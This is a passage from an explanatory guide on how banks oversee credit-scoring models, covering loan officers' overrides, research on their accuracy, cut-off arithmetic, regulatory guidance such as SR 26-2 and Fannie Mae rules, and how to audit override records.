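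| Her score fell in a grey band, and an officer declined her after a further assessment | Both |

Suppose the model lowers the baker's score because she went three months without income, and the officer adopts its recommendation. If the officer then picks "too much existing debt" from a menu because it sounds familiar, the notice is wrong, even if the baker has debts. The bank needs a reliable way to identify the factors that lowered her score. A plausible explanation written afterwards by a language model isn't enough unless the bank can trace each reason back to the scoring model.

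An accurate reason can also expose a mistake. If the letter mentions the missing income, the baker can reply that a burst pipe closed the shop. But neither the Act nor Regulation B gives her a right to have a person reconsider the decision.

Colorado tried to go further with its 2024 AI law, which, as passed, covered AI systems that help decide on loans, insurance, jobs and other important matters. A person who received an adverse decision would have been entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. In August 2025, after failing to agree on larger changes, legislators postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A lender should check which version, if any, now applies to it before designing an appeals process around the original text.

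### Whether a person in the process protects applicants

Most of these rules assume that a capable person with enough authority will protect people from a bad system. But in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the required oversight. Such policies may even do harm, because they make flawed algorithms seem safe and let the agencies and companies responsible for them shift the blame to the human reviewer.

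Green argued that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. He also argued that the public should be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead. He didn't propose removing the human reviewer.

One reply is that catching errors is only part of a reviewer's job. Züger and colleagues describe work by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who identifies nine roles for people in automated processes, including justifying a decision, preserving the dignity of the person affected and keeping the process going when the system fails. Züger and colleagues add the handling of special cases, as the officer does when she telephones the baker. A reviewer could do these things well even if she rarely noticed the model's mistakes. But Crootof criticises organisations that put people in place to absorb liability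 without training them for the job.

Reviewers do sometimes catch errors, as staff at the American child-maltreatment hotline did when a technical fault distorted some risk scores. Oversight therefore doesn't always fail, but the case also supports Green's demand for evidence, because nobody could have known that the staff would notice without looking at what they did.

Discrimination is a harder test of human review. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system designed to be fair.

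The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although the professionals' own prejudices still affected them. So making the system fairer reduced discrimination more than human oversight did. In later interviews, the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override the system.

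A reviewer who sees only a few files is unlikely to detect that a model treats groups differently. Suppose a lending model declines 30 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men with equally good finances. An officer who reviews ten women's files might see three refusals instead of two, and each may look reasonable on its own. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference statistically, the bank would need to compare about 290 women with 290 similar men. An auditor with access to all the files is better placed to make this comparison, and can also test whether officers override the model more readily for some groups than for others.

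Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute in Germany, complains in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". The AI Act also sets requirements for a system's data and accuracy, so it doesn't rely on oversight alone. But it stops short of what Green asked for. A lender must describe its human oversight in the rights assessment, but Article 26 doesn't explicitly require it to show that the oversight works.

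Before it introduces a model, a bank could gather evidence on whether its officers would override discriminatory recommendations. It could invent pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, attach a recommendation to approve one and decline the other, and send the two to different officers. If the officers mostly follow the recommendations, the bank will know that it can't rely on them to correct a discriminatory model.

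## What happens when loan officers depart from a model's recommendation

Most experiments on reliance use invented cases, but a few researchers have studied lenders' decisions on real loan applications. Some asked whether staff improve on a model's recommendations, while others asked whether a model outperforms staff who work without it. The answers can differ, because a model that outperforms a loan officer working alone may still make mistakes that she could correct.

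### More discretion for trade creditors

Suppliers often deliver goods and let the customer pay later, which makes them lenders. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment with 428 such suppliers, which together had almost 500,000 customers. All of them used Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicted which customers would pay on time and recommended a credit limit for each. How far staff could depart from that limit depended on their company's own controls.

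At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers an on-screen slider that started at the recommended limit. Staff could move it up or down if they had expertise or private information about the customer. Moving the slider changed the credit report that most of them used to document their decisions, so they could depart from the model and still follow their employer's procedures. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment. Because both groups still used the model, the experiment compares staff who had more discretion with staff who had less, rather than people with a machine.

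Before the slider appeared, the amount suppliers lent differed from the recommended limit by about 51 per cent on average. That gap then grew 18 per cent more in the group with the slider than in the group without it, which on the paper's scale appears to mean 18 percentage points. Total lending didn't change detectably, so staff mostly moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases.

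Some loan officers seem to have had information that wasn't available to the model. Officers had recorded comments on 18 per cent of the customers for whom they departed most from the model, compared with 6 per cent of the others. One comment in the suppliers' files was about a rumour that a firm had lost its largest customer.

The researchers then measured how much of each supplier's credit became overdue over the next two months:

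| Type of customer | Change in overdue share, slider group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| All customers | −13 points |
| Private firms without social media accounts | −18 points |
| Private firms with social media accounts | −5 points (could be chance) |
| Publicly traded firms | −1 point (could be chance) |
| Firms with many competing suppliers | +25 points (borderline) |

Extra discretion clearly helped with private firms that had no social media accounts, which made up only about 11 per cent of the private-firm records in one of the paper's main analyses. With other private firms, suppliers did about as well without the slider. Costello and colleagues suggest that models can now use online information that used to give people an advantage, whereas earlier research had treated all small private firms as well suited to human judgement.

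Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, discretion seems to have made credit outcomes worse. The evidence on late payment is borderline, but the slider group also sent slightly more of these customers' debts to collection agencies. The slider group's total orders rose much more than the control group's, though the extra growth could be anything from a few per cent to almost a fourfold rise. The order data didn't distinguish between customers, so it is unclear whether the extra orders came from the contested ones.

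Costello and colleagues suggest that staff accepted more risk in exchange for sales. The model predicted only late payment, so if they are right, some departures that look like mistakes by that measure may have been good business decisions. Two months is too short to tell. Costello served on the advisory board of the company that ran the service.

### A lender that brought its officers back

A more recent paper, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small-business owners. The company's loan officers made every decision until 2020, and an AI system made them all from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought officers back because a new cap on interest rates, 24 per cent for this company, had limited how much more the AI could charge risky borrowers, and because it wanted to reach customers for whom soft information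 might matter.

The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. It suggests terms even when it recommends refusing the loan. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who reads the AI's report and meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the colleague who handled the application. The officer makes the final decision and must record the reasons.

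The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61 per cent of them, which makes those approvals "low-side overrides". On average, officers lent more than the AI recommended (about 162,000 yuan compared with 127,000), for longer terms (25 months compared with 17) and at a lower rate (14.5 per cent compared with 18.2).

To estimate how much profit the officers added, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with the profit the company would have made on the AI's terms. In the paper's example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 per cent, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 per cent. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan and the company made 5,933 yuan. The AI's limit was half as large, so the researchers assumed the borrower would have drawn half as much, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. The officer therefore added 2,442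 yuan, or 2.44 per cent of the amount borrowed.

Across all the loans, officers raised profit by an average of 0.209 per cent of the amount borrowed, and by an average of 1,044 yuan a loan. The standard deviation was far larger than the average, at 6.164 percentage points. Officers increased profit on 57 per cent of loans and reduced it on about 43 per cent.

The average gain is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. In the example, the officer's measured gain comes from lending more rather than from spotting a better borrower, and loan size explained far more of the variation in officers' results than interest rates or terms did. The calculation also assumes that borrowers would have repaid equally well on the AI's terms, including those the AI would have refused. It therefore leaves out any benefit from the AI turning away late payers, although about 16 per cent of the loans were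 more than ten days late at some point. This matters less here than it would at a bank with heavy losses, because the company eventually recovers the principal on almost all its loans.

### Where the officers helped and where they did harm

Differences between loans are more informative than the average. The table shows how much more or less officers added in each circumstance, in percentage points of the amount borrowed:

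| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Colleague who handled the application is in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
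| Officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval came in one of the two busiest hours | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Approval came just before or after a public holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

Officers added more when they used soft information. Explanations of unusual cash flow, such as the baker's burst pipe, were associated with an extra 440 yuan for every 100,000 borrowed. In one real case, an officer noted that the borrower's debts had recently risen to pay for renovations that were now complete.

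Personal ties and targets had the opposite effect. Officers may have been more lenient with people from their own province. They also did worse when they had approved fewer loans that day than colleagues had typically approved by the same time of day in the previous week. The company encouraged officers to compete by displaying everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

The evidence on algorithm aversion is less direct. Officers lost the most when borrowers already had loans from other lenders. Chen and colleagues attribute this to aversion, because the AI is better at complicated cases and the officers' screen marks these borrowers with a special tag. They also treat requests for documents that the AI had already processed as a sign of distrust. But complicated debts may be hard for people to judge, and an officer might ask for bank statements because something in the interview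 worried her. The effect of document requests was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the other circumstances. One officer did express aversion openly, claiming that officers with more than ten years' experience had better judgement than the model.

The researchers interpret the losses during busy hours and around holidays as a sign of mental fatigue, though rushing might cause the same mistakes. Together with controls for the month, the industry and the officer, all these circumstances explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in results. The findings describe tendencies across thousands of loans and can't show whether a particular override was wise.

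Chen and colleagues could study only approved loans, because privacy rules prevent the company from keeping records of applicants it rejects. The company told them that officers rarely reject anyone the AI would accept. If so, almost all the missing applicants were rejected by both the AI and the officer, and nearly all the disagreements are in the data. But nobody can calculate what share of the AI's rejections the officers overturned, or how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

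### When pay depends on loan quality

For the first half of 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating loan officers, which may have led them to focus on approving more loans. On 1 July it began evaluating officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans they had approved over the previous 12 months.

After the change, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains. Losses on loans to people from the officer's own province shrank enough that they could be due to chance. Both changes are what the company would expect if officers were looking harder for useful information and doing fewer favours.

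Other problems got worse. Officers lost more when they had fallen behind their colleagues, perhaps because half of their evaluation still depended on volume. The losses linked to complicated debts, document requests and busy hours also grew. Chen and colleagues suggest that when officers' pay depended on loan quality, they relied less on the AI and found the decisions more tiring.

The new policy may not have caused all of this. The company had no comparison group, and at about the same time it separated the loan department from the department that finds borrowers. The study also leaves out loans with drawings that weren't yet due, which may have removed more loans from the second half of the year than from the first.

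Paying officers for volume can also make them rely too much on a model. As Costello and colleagues summarise it, *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) found that officers with incentives to bring in more loans disregarded soft information and relied more on a model based on hard information, and that their loans later performed worse. An officer paid this way may skip the call to the baker and use the time to process another application.

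### Disagreeing in the right cases

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested what helps people choose when to depart from an algorithm. In a field experiment on loan applications, the researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, though the benefit differed across the four combinations.

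The algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from evaluators correcting a relatively small number of mistakes. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that evaluators were more likely to disagree, and to be right, when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself. Suppose the bank's model recommends declining the baker and lists "steady monthly income" in her favour but "no income for three months" against her. These factors conflict, so the officer has a specific reason to check the bank statements.

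Seeing the rationale made evaluators' overrides more selective and more effective, though not much more frequent. According to Lu, the main benefit was fewer wrongful rejections, without a significant increase in approvals of people who later defaulted.

Wang and colleagues also found that differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but didn't improve the joint decisions. An officer who weighs the evidence differently from the model therefore needs some sign of which of them is right.

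Loan officers did harm when they disagreed with the model too often. As earlier examples showed, an officer who overrides an accurate model without a specific reason introduces far more errors than she corrects.

Lu and Zhang (2025), two of the same researchers, ran a related experiment with a large Asian microloan company, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?*. Evaluators who had both a large amount of information and an explanation of the machine's decision significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone, and gender gaps also shrank. Evaluators who had only one of the two did not improve on the machine's decisions.

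Lu and Zhang attribute this to active rethinking, in which evaluators connected newly noticed facts with others they had overlooked. Some of these connections could correct the machine's mistakes. An explanation may therefore be of little use to an officer who has nothing to check it against. This fits the earlier finding that explanations work best when people can verify them. However, the two loan experiments have similar designs and share two researchers, so they support each other less than results from unrelated teams would.

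### Why models have beaten people

Two other studies compared a model directly with people, and the model performed better in both. Chen and colleagues summarise these studies and explain how they differ from research on officers who see a model's recommendation.

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) uses data from a small-business lender in China. A machine-learning model outperformed the loan officers because they had trouble processing hard information. They used less of it than the model did and gave more weight to whatever stood out. They also tended to assume that risk changes at a constant rate. For example, an officer might assume that every extra 10,000 yuan of debt adds the same risk, even though the risk may rise sharply once repayments exceed the borrower's monthly income.

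*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares automated and human underwriting of car loans. A trade article, CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*, describes the research as a randomised experiment covering 2 million applications in 40 American states. Automated underwriting outperformed human underwriters, partly because the humans had an incentive to offer loans too cheaply to win customers. The humans were also worse at processing hard information in complex cases.

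Both causes also appear when people work with a model. The suppliers with a slider took more risk on customers they had to compete for, and the Chinese officers lost the most on borrowers with several debts. But neither Liu nor Jansen and colleagues tested whether human review makes a model's decisions worse. Even if a model processes the baker's bank statements better than any officer, its data may not include the burst pipe.

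### Conditions that recur

Officers have helped most when they had information that the model lacked. The suppliers' staff helped with firms that had little public presence, and the Chinese officers gained from what they learned in interviews. This advantage may shrink as models use more data, and it apparently did for private firms with social media accounts. Yet the Chinese lender's AI used more than 20,000 variables, and officers still improved on it when they learned about family support or the reason for a cash-flow gap.

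Loan officers who depart from a model's recommendation have often done worst when they wanted something besides a sound loan, such as a sale, a favour for someone from home or a higher place in the rankings shown on the meeting room screen. More training in how the model works wouldn't remove those motives.

The studies are harder to reconcile on how often officers should depart from a model. Wang and colleagues found that frequent disagreement did harm, but the Chinese officers raised profit on average, and the AI had advised against 61 per cent of the loans they approved. One explanation is that this AI recommends refusal whenever the risk exceeds the company's limit, so an officer could agree with its estimate of the risk and still think the loan worth making. The 61 per cent also covers only approved loans, so officers may have followed most of the AI's recommendations to refuse.

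These lenders also differ too much from a bank for it to copy any of their figures. The suppliers charged no interest and profited from the goods they sold. The Chinese company can recover money by pressuring a borrower's relatives, and it operates in a country without personal bankruptcy. Credit2B introduced its neural network in 2017, while the Chinese lender's AI in 2024 used other methods, including gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision trees. Both systems scored borrowers, so the results may not apply to a language model that writes a persuasive credit memo. Chen and colleagues expect the value of human intervention to change as AI advances.

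## Setting override rules in lending

A bank's override rules should let a loan officer approve the baker once she has confirmed the burst pipe. They should also stop her from approving someone because he comes from her home province, or because she is behind her colleagues that day. The bank therefore has to decide where to set its cut-off, how much evidence justifies an exception, and who checks the evidence.

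### From score to decision

At a typical lender, an application goes through these steps:

1. The model estimates the applicant's chance of default.
2. Software compares the estimate with the bank's cut-off. It approves applicants who are well on the safe side and declines those who are well on the risky side.
3. The software sends files near the cut-off, in what lenders call the referral band, to a loan officer.
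4. The officer checks the documents, telephones the applicant if necessary, and decides.
5. If the decision exceeds her authority, a second person has to approve it.
6. She records a reason code, which is a label from a fixed list, such as "new contract verified".

Züger and colleagues reconstructed a similar process in Germany, partly from 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The process covers consumer loans of up to about one million euros. The lender's system combines the bank's own data with a credit agency's score and shows staff a traffic light. Green means they should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear answer, so a risk analyst reviews the file, considers other criteria and decides largely independently of the system.

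Some applications don't fit the system at all. One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment would easily cover the gap, but the system recorded only that he had no income. In another case, staff processed a home loan for parents on parental leave entirely by hand. Online applicants may have no way to explain such circumstances because the form has no free-text field.

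These interviews show where lenders want human judgement, but not how often staff use it or whether the resulting loans perform well.

### Low-side and high-side overrides

In a *low-side override*, the lender approves an applicant whom the model's cut-off would decline. In a *high-side override*, the lender declines an applicant whom the cut-off would approve. The names suit credit scores, where a higher number means a safer borrower, so the applicant in a low-side override scored below the cut-off. They are confusing when the model reports a chance of default, because that applicant's number is then above the cut-off.

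The German risk analyst who decides a yellow-light file isn't overriding anything, because the system made no recommendation. A bank should count such decisions separately. Otherwise it could halve its override rate by showing more yellow lights, even though its staff would be using more discretion. It also needs a separate category for decisions in which officers accept the recommendation to lend but change the amount or the interest rate.

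If a loan officer approves an applicant the model recommended declining (a low-side override) and the borrower defaults, the bank can trace the default to that officer. Mistakes in the other direction, when an officer declines an applicant the model recommended approving (a high-side override), never come to light because no loan is made. Officers therefore have a reason to use high-side overrides too often, and a bank that restricts only low-side overrides will make this worse.

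### Deriving the cut-off

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 500 and a default loses it 4,500. If *p* is the chance of default, then:

expected gain = 500 × (1 − *p*) − 4,500 × *p* = 500 − 5,000*p*

The gain is zero when *p* is 0.10, so the bank should lend below a 10 per cent chance of default and decline above it. (The baker's bank, where defaults were slightly costlier, had a cut-off of about 9 per cent.)

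The right cut-off depends on the type of loan. If the borrower offered security that reduced the loss from a default to 2,000, the bank would break even at a 20 per cent chance of default. An officer who approves a secured loan at 15 per cent may be correcting a cut-off set for unsecured loans. If so, the bank should change the cut-off for secured loans instead of making her override it each time.

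### How much evidence an override needs

Now suppose the model estimates an applicant's chance of default at 12 per cent. The bank would lose an average of 100 on each loan to such applicants. The officer learns that this applicant has just signed a contract with a large customer, and she confirms it with the customer. The bank's records show that such a contract halves the odds of default.

A 12 per cent chance means odds of 12 to 88, or about 0.1364. Halving the odds gives 0.0682, which is a chance of about 6.38 per cent. The expected gain is now 500 − 5,000 × 0.0638, or about 181, so she should approve the loan.

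If the model had already counted the contract, the 12 per cent would include its benefit. The officer would be counting it twice, the same mistake the radiologists made with the AI's predictions. She would believe she had earned the bank 181 when she had cost it 100.

Partial overlap is harder to spot. The model may have no data on the contract but may already take into account the customer's first payments into the applicant's account. The officer then still learns something new from the contract, but it lowers the odds of default by less than half. If it lowers them by only a tenth, the chance of default falls to about 10.9 per cent and the loan still loses money on average.

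An officer can't avoid double counting unless she knows what information the model uses. That may be difficult to find out if the bank bought the model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a vendor may not reveal its code, data or method. Even staff who use a system constantly can misunderstand it. Some of the German advisers called their system AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. A bank could list the model's inputs, with the date of each, on the officer's screen. She could then tell, for example, that data from last month can't reflect a contract the applicant signed last week.

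The further an applicant is from the cut-off, the stronger the evidence has to be:

| Model's estimate of the chance of default | Expected gain from lending | Change in the odds of default needed to reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +250 | Rise of 111% |
| 8% | +100 | Rise of 28% |
| 12% | −100 | Fall of 19% |
| 15% | −250 | Fall of 37% |
| 20% | −500 | Fall of 56% |
| 30% | −1,000 | Fall of 74% |

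A loan officer can override a rejection on moderately favourable information if the applicant's predicted risk of default is 12 per cent, but at 30 per cent the officer needs evidence that the model's assessment is plainly wrong, such as another person's debts on the applicant's credit file.

### Deciding which files to refer

The same arithmetic shows how wide the referral band should be. Suppose an officer's check rarely reveals anything that would more than halve or double the odds of default. Halving the odds brings an applicant under the cut-off only if the model's estimate was below about 18 per cent, and doubling them pushes an applicant over it only if the estimate was above about 5 per cent. Outside that range, the check would almost never change the decision.

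If each check costs the bank 25 in staff time, checking applicants at 12 per cent pays for itself when more than about one in seven has evidence as good as the contract. That threshold rises to one in four at 15 per cent and seven in ten at 17 per cent, so the bank might end the band at around 15 per cent.

The retiring man with the severance payment would fall outside this band, because a system that treats him as having no income would estimate his risk at far above 15 per cent. Yet his evidence is much stronger than a new contract. The bank therefore needs a second way to refer files to an officer, based on the applicant's circumstances rather than the score. It could ask every applicant whether their income has recently changed or is about to, and refer anyone who says yes and can document the change.

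### Turning the arithmetic into rules

The bank can specify which reasons justify an override. Good reasons include a fact that the model lacks and proof that its data are wrong or out of date. A good feeling about the customer does not justify an override, nor does the claim that a competitor will lend to him if the bank doesn't. A long relationship with the bank probably doesn't either, because the model is likely to include it already.

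For low-side overrides, the evidence and the authority could depend on the model's estimate:

| Model's estimate | Evidence | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% | A document or call that confirms a specific fact missing from the model's inputs | The officer |
| 15–25% | The same, plus a written explanation of why the fact changes the risk so much | The officer and a second approver |
| Above 25% | Proof that the model's data are wrong, or a special case on the bank's list | A senior credit manager |

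These bands are only an illustration. A bank would also set limits by loan size, since an error on a loan of 200,000 costs more than one on a loan of 5,000.

The second approver shouldn't work in sales or have a target for the number of loans. A second signature guarantees little, as the experiment with two-person crews showed, so she should read the evidence and reach her own view before she sees what the first officer decided.

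High-side overrides also need a specific reason. A business adviser told Züger and colleagues that he might see nothing wrong with a customer, but a colleague might refuse the loan because the bank had once had a default in that industry. One default is very weak evidence. If a bank makes 20 loans in an industry, each with an independent 8 per cent chance of default, the chance of at least one default is about 81 per cent. Yet each loan at that level of risk has an expected gain of 100, which the bank gives up by refusing it. The officer should have to name a problem specific to the applicant, such as the loss of the applicant's largest customer.

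Reason codes make these rules enforceable if the codes are specific. A code such as "strong application" is too vague because it could describe any applicant. If the list includes "other", the bank should require a written explanation each time staff choose it and review those explanations, because frequent use of "other" means the list is missing a reason. The override code is separate from the reasons a lender must give a declined applicant, but the two must be consistent.

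### Limiting the number of overrides

Even with good rules, a bank won't know for months or years whether its officers' evidence is as strong as they think. If the evidence is worthless, overrides at 12 per cent lose an average of 100 each. Two hundred of them would lose about 20,000, and officers might approve hundreds more before the first defaults appeared. Limiting the number of overrides limits these losses while the bank waits to find out.

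A fixed monthly quota is a crude way to limit low-side overrides, in which a loan officer approves an applicant the model would decline. She would have to refuse a well-documented applicant late in the month if her colleagues had used up the quota, and she might approve a doubtful one early in the month while there was still room. A better limit would trigger more scrutiny. Once low-side overrides passed, say, 5 per cent of the files the model would decline, each further one could need a second approver until someone had found out why there were so many.

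### When to change the model instead

Reason codes help distinguish between the possible causes of frequent overrides. Suppose officers made 240 low-side overrides in six months and cited parental leave in 90 of them. The model evidently treats a temporary fall in income as permanent. The bank should add a question about leave to the application form and rebuild the model to use the answer, so that parents no longer depend on getting a sympathetic officer.

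If officers give many different reasons for their overrides but nearly all the overrides concern applicants between 10 and 12 per cent, the officers may think the cut-off is too strict. Managers should then recalculate what the bank earns and loses on these loans. If most of the overrides come from one officer, the model and the cut-off may both be fine.

Rebuilding the model could lead it to approve people who are unemployed. The loans to parents on leave may have performed well because officers checked that each parent had a job to return to. A new model trained on those loans without a record of the check might treat a gap in income as harmless. The bank has to give the model the result of the check as well as the outcome of the loan. It should also keep letting officers override the model, since the form won't cover the next unusual circumstance either.

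### American guidance on overrides

Until April 2026, American supervisors gave banks much the same advice. Their main guidance on models, a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, told banks to document overrides, examine the reasons for them and track how they turned out. It treated a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, as a sign that the model might need revision. Even a bank with excellent officers therefore had to ask what they knew that the model left out.

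On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced SR 11-7 with the shorter SR 26-2. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also issued a bulletin that day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrawing its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. SR 26-2 has no section on credit scoring to take its place.

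The word "override" doesn't appear in SR 26-2. The law firm Orrick's comparison, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), lists override analysis among the detailed topics that the agencies dropped. The closest passages in SR 26-2 cover adjusting a model's output, tracking exceptions, and comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes. A bank could reasonably apply all of these to its officers' overrides, but nothing in the text prompts it to.

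SR 26-2 also carries less weight. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick puts the old threshold at $1 billion.

The guidance now excludes some lending tools, including deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A traffic light like the German one might therefore not count as a model, although the credit agency's score that feeds it probably would. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), so a bank that uses a language model to write credit memos has to choose its own controls. The OCC said in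 April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks manage model risk and use AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects views but doesn't itself create rules.

There is a fair case for the lighter approach. According to Orrick, industry feedback and the OCC's comments suggested that banks, especially small ones, were being held to the old guidance more rigidly than the agencies had intended. A bank with two loan officers may learn more by discussing each override than by calculating an override rate. A large lender is different because no one there sees more than a fraction of the overrides. The Federal Reserve still encourages banks to use feedback from a model's users to improve it, and a well-documented override is among the most precise feedback an officer can give.

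The European Banking Authority expects lenders that use automated models for credit decisions to have procedures for overriding the models and escalating cases. This expectation is set out in its guidelines on loan origination and monitoring, which have applied since June 2021.

### Selling mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

American mortgage lenders that use AI also face requirements from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Each company now has its own. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* explains that a lender's ability to sell its loans depends on meeting these requirements, whether or not it is a bank.

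Freddie Mac announced its AI requirements for lenders in *Selling Updates* (2025), and they took effect on 3 March 2026. American Banker's *Freddie Mac updates selling guide to mandate AI policies* reports that lenders must show they have effective processes for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. These terms match three of the four functions in NIST's framework. Lenders must also set a risk tolerance and monitor their AI tools for threats to data integrity.

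Fannie Mae's rules followed on 6 August 2026. Its *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), issued as a letter that April, requires a lender to have written policies on how it develops and uses AI. The lender must explain these policies to the staff concerned and name an owner who reviews them at least once a year. It must also hold its vendors to rules at least as protective.

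The April letter does not specifically address overrides or human review. A lender could have a policy, an owner and an annual review without knowing how often its underwriters depart from a model or why. But Fannie Mae can ask a lender to disclose what AI it uses, for what purpose, and with what safeguards. A lender that names human review as a safeguard can expect to be asked how it works, and its override rules and reason codes would be a good answer.

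Unlike SR 26-2, the letter also covers generative AI used in making or servicing loans. A bank that drafts its mortgage memos with a language model therefore has no supervisory guidance on model risk for that tool, but it has contractual duties to Fannie Mae if it sells the loans to the company.

Fannie Mae updated the letter on 21 October 2026. Fannie Mae's public list of such letters, *Selling Policy Communications*, gives the date but doesn't describe the change. The letter also requires lenders to follow Fannie Mae's *Information Security and Business Resiliency Supplement*, which has a new section on AI. Fannie Mae now calls AI "super intelligence" but says the new name doesn't change what the rules cover. Lenders have until 18 January 2027 to comply fully with the new supplement.

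## Auditing reliance in lending

Even a bank with good override rules needs to know whether its loan officers' overrides improve its lending and whether officers properly check the files where they agree with the model. An auditor can test both only if the bank kept enough information about each decision.

### The records an audit needs

For each application, the bank should record:

- the model's recommendation, the estimate behind it, the cut-off that day and the model version
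- what the officer saw and in what order, including any explanation or warning
- which documents she opened and how long she spent
- her final decision, including the amount and interest rate
- her reason for any override, with the evidence
- what happened to the loan

The records should also show which files an officer saw. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, a handbook for bank examiners, describes software that sorts applications into automatic approvals, automatic declines, recommended approvals and recommended declines. Staff generally review only the recommended ones. If officers decline 280 of 7,000 applicants the model would approve, they seem to override it 4 per cent of the time. But if software approved 5,600 of those applicants automatically, the officers saw only the other 1,400 and declined 20 per cent of them.

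Staff can also change a model's answer without overriding it, by altering its inputs. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, studied 37,449 risk ratings of business borrowers at a large American bank. Managers there could alter a company's balance-sheet figures before the bank's scorecard produced its rating, and the data didn't show when they had. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to monitor altered inputs as well as overrides. A bank can monitor altered inputs by storing the original figure alongside the new one.

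Defaults alone may be a poor measure of how loans turned out. Harding and Vasconcelos found only 359 defaults in their data, partly because commercial lenders often renegotiate loans. The bank should therefore record renegotiations and late payments too. It should also compare loans of the same age, since a loan made last month has had little time to go wrong.

The Federal Reserve says internal auditors should generally evaluate a bank's controls on models rather than duplicate them. The credit-risk team can produce the override reports, while the auditor checks a sample of files to see whether the stated reasons match the evidence.

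### Reading the override report

Experian's *Monitoring your new account acquisition decisions* lists the usual reports on override rates, the reasons for overrides, and each officer's overrides and decisions. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter, tells examiners of credit-card lenders to check that managers review such reports and to determine how overrides affect the quality of the bank's loans. The chapter's text dates from March 2007.

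Suppose a bank audits 10,000 applications from two years ago, and officers reviewed every one:

| | Model would approve | Model would decline |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Officers followed the model | 6,720 | 2,850 |
| Officers overrode the model | 280 (4.0%) | 150 (5.0%) |
| Outcome of the overrides | Unknown | 18 defaults |

As in the earlier example, a repaid loan earns the bank 500 and a default costs it 4,500, so it breaks even when 10 per cent of loans default.

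Of the 150 loans that officers approved against the model's recommendation, 12 per cent defaulted. The bank lost 15,000 on them, but a few defaults more or fewer could be due to luck. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a percentage, runs from about 8 to 18 per cent. Overrides like these would earn the bank an average of 100 each at a default rate of 8 per cent and lose it 400 each at 18 per cent, so the auditor can't tell whether their true default rate is below the break-even rate of 10 per cent. The bank would need about 1,900 such loans to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true default rate of 12 per cent from one of 10 per cent.

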